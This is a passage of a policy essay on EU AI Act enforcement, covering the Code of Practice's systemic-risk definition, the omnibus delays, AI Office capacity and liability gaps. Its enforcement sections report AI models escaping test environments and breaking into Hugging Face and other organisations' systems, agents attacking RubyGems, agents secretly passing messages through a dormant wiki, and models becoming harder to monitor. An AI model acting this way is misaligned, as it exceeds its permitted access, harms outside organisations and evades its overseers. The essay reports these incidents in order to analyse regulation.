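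Classifying a model is a separate step from listing its risks. A model can enter the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities or, if the Commission designates it, because of its reach. The signatories said that once a model was in the tier, its provider had to assess all the systemic risks it might pose. In their view, the drafters had reused a test for choosing models to exclude risks. They compared the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which a platform designated as very large must assess a broad set of risks.

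Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. DeepSeek said R1 fell below the computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because so many people used it. If DeepSeek then signed the Code as drafted, it might never have to address R1's biases, even though the model's wide use was the reason for supervising it.

### Article 3(65) in full

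The signatories did not quote the whole definition. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model.

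The letter's quotation begins partway through the second condition and so omits the first. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The drafters of the Code were therefore using a test that Parliament and the Council had both voted for.

This weakens the argument about classification most. The AI Act uses high-impact capabilities both to classify models and to define the risks, so the overlap that the signatories blamed on the drafters is in the law itself. The Digital Services Act is a poor guide here because it does not tie a platform's risks to unusually advanced capabilities.

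The signatories had a stronger case when they said that fundamental rights belong in the definition of systemic risk. A risk to those rights can be systemic if it meets the other conditions, but it is unclear what "specific" means. On a strict reading, a risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it, which would usually exclude bias in hiring. On a looser reading, a risk counts if advanced capabilities make it considerably worse.

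CDT gave evidence that this can happen with discrimination, citing research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against people who used it. It also noted that providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd to require a company to report such a breach but not to look for the risk beforehand.

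The looser reading seems better because it gives the words about capabilities some effect and is consistent with recital 110, which names bias and discrimination. But it still requires providers to consider whether a particular risk has much to do with the model's advanced capabilities. Van Sparrentak did not want that test and said providers should assess these risks "without a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", as quoted in DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*. The Act itself contains at least one such criterion, which only a change in the law could remove.

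### The reply, and the final Code

The Commission told Meyer that it would answer the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position" until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the drafters, praised what the letter said about the law's scope and noted its suggestions for better wording.

The drafters had already accepted in the third draft that the risks on the second list were serious, but thought them "better addressed" by other laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems. This is reasonable for some harms, and having two regulators check the same thing is a real drawback, as Voss himself had complained in 2023.

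It works less well for the recruitment firm. CDT points out that the maker of a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing adequate technical information. Bias from the underlying model may not be among them. The Digital Services Act does not help either unless the model's maker also runs a very large platform or search engine.

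Benifei suspected another motive, telling Meyer that there was pressure from the United States, where the Trump administration opposed European technology rules. But he said it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy Washington, "because it would never be enough". He and other former negotiators had just met the AI Office's experts, and he came away thinking the changes could still be reversed.

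The final Code of 10 July 2025 went some way towards this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) kept the four compulsory risks but dropped the separate list of optional ones. A signatory must now consider five types of risk (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and list any potentially systemic risks its model could pose. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. It then analyses each listed risk and decides which are systemic.

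At that stage, the three conditions of Article 3(65) reappear as "essential characteristics". A company can still conclude that its model's bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities and assess it no further. But it must now consider bias, and if a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, that growth now counts in favour of treating the risk as systemic. The signatories of the March letter got about half of what they wanted, and the rest would have been hard to get given the text of the Act.

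### Late changes and a cautious welcome

Lawmakers objected again the day before the Code was published. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a cross-party group including Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak had sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal" of parts of the Code, including public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reported that they asked how these changes respected due process when Parliament had not been consulted and most providers had reportedly received the full text. Voss said the group still felt that the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

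A week later Benifei and McNamara welcomed the finished Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", as quoted in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that they acknowledged the lobbying and the geopolitical pressure, asked every provider to sign the whole Code, and said that its effect would depend on whether the AI Office could monitor how providers applied it and act where necessary. Benifei told Andrews that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

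The two men may still have objected to the late changes. Once the text was final, a Code with few signatories would have left the AI Office to settle each company's methods separately. Meta refused to sign anyway. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, thought the Code was too prescriptive and went beyond the scope of the Act, which is nearly the opposite of Voss's complaint.

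### Calls to stop the clock

Technology companies and some of their customers also wanted more time. In July 2025, the Commission replied that it would not pause the Act's legal deadlines, but it was willing to discuss when signatories should implement the Code and suggested the end of the year. The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned.

The Commission did give way on other parts of the Act. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the AI omnibus, a law to amend the Act. The main change was to the rules, due to apply from 2 August 2026, for high-risk AI systems such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that these rules would instead start once technical standards or other compliance tools were available, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

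The Commission wanted later deadlines because the standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and some governments had been slow to name the authorities that would check compliance. A small firm would have had to pay for compliance work in 2026 without knowing whether the standards would later require something else. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE also considered the extension reasonable.

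Opponents answered that people affected by these systems would wait longer for protection. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, objected to the delay and said that the omnibus proposals went far beyond targeted changes. The Commission had not carried out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description is hard to accept for a law that postpones the rules on hiring and credit by more than a year. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, raised the broader concern that EU digital law would remain open to pressure "whenever safeguards become inconvenient".

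The case for delay resembles the three governments' objection to "un-tested norms" in 2023, but those governments wanted to replace binding duties with a code. The omnibus kept the binding duties on high-risk systems and postponed their start. Missing standards are a fair reason for the delay, provided the new date holds.

### Parliament's votes on the omnibus

Parliament appointed McNamara and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, as rapporteurs. McNamara had urged the Commission in 2025 to resist any weakening of the Code. He then helped steer a postponement through Parliament, but it applied to the rules on high-risk systems and did not change the duties on models.

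The two committees approved the rapporteurs' report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They accepted the delay but, like the Council, wanted fixed dates instead of a start that depended on when the standards arrived. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted this as its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to Foxxe Labs' *European Parliament Approves Major AI Act Amendments, Delays High-Risk System Rules*. Negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May, and the committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions.

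Parliament approved the delays by a less comfortable margin in the final vote on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that French Socialists voted against the deal in the decisive vote, most French members of Renew abstained, and the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support it.

The 231 members who voted against or abstained did not all want stricter rules. The Patriots had tabled a motion to reject the deal. According to Pisonero Hernàndez, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, the European Conservatives and Reformists had proposed loosening the Act further, for instance by stating that it does not apply to researching, testing or developing systems and models before release. The vote therefore can't show how many MEPs objected to the delay itself.

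The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) and, for the marking of AI-generated content, in iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*:

- **2 December 2026:** marking of AI-generated content. The original date was 2 August 2026. The Commission and the Council had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market, and Parliament three.
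- **2 August 2027:** at least one regulatory sandbox in each member state, where companies can test AI under supervision.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, sixteen months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Parliament's summary lists no change to the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce them still began on 2 August 2026. The omnibus strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both. The office can inspect premises in that role.

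The omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Fifteen months earlier, the third draft had put both kinds of material on its second list, among the risks that the drafters thought other laws would handle better.

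The Code's drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list of risks, citing the AI Act's rules on AI systems as one reason. For recruitment tools, those rules now start in December 2027. Until then, a ten-person firm with such a tool has no duty under the Act's high-risk rules to check it for bias, though data protection and equality law still apply. If the company that made the underlying model signed the Code, it has to consider discrimination but may decide that the risk isn't systemic.

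## Lawmakers' demands once enforcement began in August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the rules for models began to apply, the Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. It could demand documents, test models, require changes, restrict a model's availability and impose fines. Parliament's negotiators had wanted most of these powers since 2023, and MEPs now pressed the Commission to use them.

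The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its maker for breaking the rules. If the ten-person recruitment firm's supplier refuses to explain what its model can do, the firm can now complain to an authority with the power to fine. But someone at the AI Office has to follow up the complaint.

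### The AI Office's staff

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, had counted about 85 people at the Office, only about 30 of them assigned to the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 working on the rules within a year. Later figures are hard to compare because they count different things:

- More than 140 people work in the whole Office, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these numbers in reply to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
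- The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
- The Office was adding 38 people at the end of July, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

The figures of 36 and 40 probably describe the same unit at different times. Neither is the total number of people enforcing the Act, because another of the Office's six units handles regulation and compliance. Even if all 38 newcomers are added to the 140, the total is about 180, which is still some way short of Voss's target, and some of those people promote AI research and innovation and do no supervision.

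Besides its funding problems, the Office has to compete with AI companies for the same specialists (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*), so the Commission also plans to use outside scientists and specialised safety firms. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* earlier listed a lead scientific adviser among the hard-to-fill posts. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, and a panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet.

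### The incidents and the Commission's questions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July.

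In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, and researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

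KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) adds that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

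Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This modestly supports the argument that Parliament's negotiators made against self-regulation in 2023, because voluntary cooperation did not satisfy the Office, whereas an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

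In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Four months after the first disclosure, the Commission was still asking for information as basic as the number of incidents.

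None of these steps was a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing advanced models from both companies by 10 September, but it does not enforce the AI Act.

Reporting of serious incidents has been uneven so far. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the incident dated from the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems.

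### Benifei, Voss and the pace of enforcement

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that after the Hugging Face incident Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, and that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In September he told Soares that the Office could already obtain access to models, test them, require mitigation and restrict or recall dangerous ones on the EU market. He said the Commission had to give the Office "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately".

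His complaint about the blog post is fair. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that almost everything known about the break-in came from the company responsible, although Hugging Face had detected it independently. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, found out what was happening on the wiki.

More staff alone would not have solved this, because officials in Brussels cannot see tests inside a company's laboratory. The Office depends on the company or a whistleblower to report what went wrong. Benifei also wants dissuasive fines, and fining companies that fail to report might help more than further hiring, but the Commission could not yet impose such fines in July.

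Parliament itself has less leverage. When its internal market committee asked Anthropic's head of public policy to testify, the company sent someone else. Van Sparrentak concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe", according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

Voss criticised the Commission more harshly than Benifei did, although he belongs to the same German party as its president, von der Leyen. In late September he said on a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk (2026) summarises the interview in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Voss also thought von der Leyen's State of the Union speech lacked ambition on digital policy.

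Voss and Benifei agree that the Office lacks capacity. In August, Voss also told Bertuzzi he hoped its staff would "not waste their energy on niche concerns" and would follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. He did not say which concerns he considered niche.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control, and should also ask whether providers had adequately considered fundamental rights. The recruitment firm has reason to share her concern, because a safety unit of about 40 people cannot examine everything at once and a hacking incident attracts more attention than a biased model. Voss had signed the March 2025 letter asking for compulsory assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

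The political backing Benifei asked for may be harder to provide than staff. McNamara warned that the US administration might treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests". President Trump had threatened substantial tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under another digital law, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it has a reason to hesitate to enforce the rules even when a company has broken them.

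In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) want to take enforcement away from the Commission. They describe a Commission that struggles to enforce rules against companies while seeking good relations with those companies' governments. They also count 171 EU digital laws, enforced by 315 bodies. Kai Zenner runs Voss's office but wrote in a personal capacity.

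In June 2023, Parliament asked for an AI Office with its own legal personality, but it did not get this in the negotiations. Independence would help the Office resist trade pressure, but a new body would need new legislation and would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Making the Office independent would do little for anyone who needs it to act this year.

### Compensation for victims

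Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak have returned to liability, the law on who must compensate whom, partly because a fine does not repay a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove in court that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused their loss.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Members of Parliament's legal affairs committee questioned Virkkunen at length about the decision, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*. Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, says the Commission has neglected liability since its term began.

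Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, described the MEPs' concern in a podcast interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Uuk, who also writes a newsletter on the Act, said the incidents pointed to gaps in the law. He said it does not fully protect people or European businesses when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive already provides some protection. It covers software, applies to products released after 9 December 2026, and does not require victims to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a hacked company, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market.

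Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or someone should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. A hacked company would therefore usually have to sue under national law and prove fault, and most of the evidence would be in the AI company's records.

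Reviving the withdrawn 2022 directive would leave the hacked company with much the same difficulty. The directive's rules on disclosing evidence covered high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose model in a laboratory test is not normally one. Any new law would have to cover testing explicitly and let a court order the developer to hand over its logs.

Liability has a clear advantage over enforcement by the AI Office because victims can act without waiting for an official to take up their case. But it works best when a known victim has suffered a large loss. Nobody could show measurable damage from the wiki incident, and a job applicant whom a biased model ranks too low may never find out. An applicant who did find out would probably sue the employer or recruitment firm, which would then have to recover the money from the model's maker. Benifei has raised this problem of dividing responsibility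 along the supply chain.

### The open letter of November

Two other MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, supported an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the member governments meet. Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the letter, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also supported it. Parliament did not vote on it.

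The letter's supporters want the EU to follow the information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. Their position is close to Benifei's in that they do not ask for new enforcement powers. Because the strictest duties rest largely on what companies declare about themselves, they also call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI as well.

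The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, but each provider decides which other risks count as systemic. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that companies also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices. Hungary's government has gone further and suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. That would give officials much better information, but it would take many more specialists than the Office has.

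### Models still in testing

The Commission has responded to calls for new safeguards by saying that the law is sufficient. In June, Virkkunen said that the Act did not need updating for AI agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). In September, a journalist asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that a provider must manage a model's systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of building a model.

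Gori says lawyers have no clear consensus on how far this reaches, because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". The Act generally exempts tests before release, but these can still damage other people's computers.

The distinction between released and unreleased models is awkward to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved both. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that OpenAI had duties because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. On a strict reading, OpenAI would have to answer for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the internal model.

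The Commission's position is strongest for a model that a company later releases, because Article 55 covers risks from its development. It is much weaker for a model used only for research, which the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes. A statement about a model's whole life does not settle whether the Act covers that model. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

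Even if the Commission wins this argument, its toughest measures may achieve little. Removing a model from the EU market does not stop a test in California, and has no effect on a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved to another.

He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also say which measures they might require, perhaps cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. This seems the most practical approach under current law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code and sell advanced models in Europe, so the Office can question their safety practices without first deciding the status of each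 research model. It would have much less power over a laboratory that had released nothing.

In the statements described here, no MEP asks for a power to halt training. Voss wants faster enforcement and liability rules, and van Lanschot and Sieper backed a letter whose strongest demand is removal from the market. On this point the lawmakers are more cautious than the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who supported Amodei's idea of a slowdown.

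Benifei told Soares he preferred clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility" over a ban on research. This is slightly at odds with his view that the necessary powers already exist. Those powers exist for models on the market, but clearer rules on testing would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.
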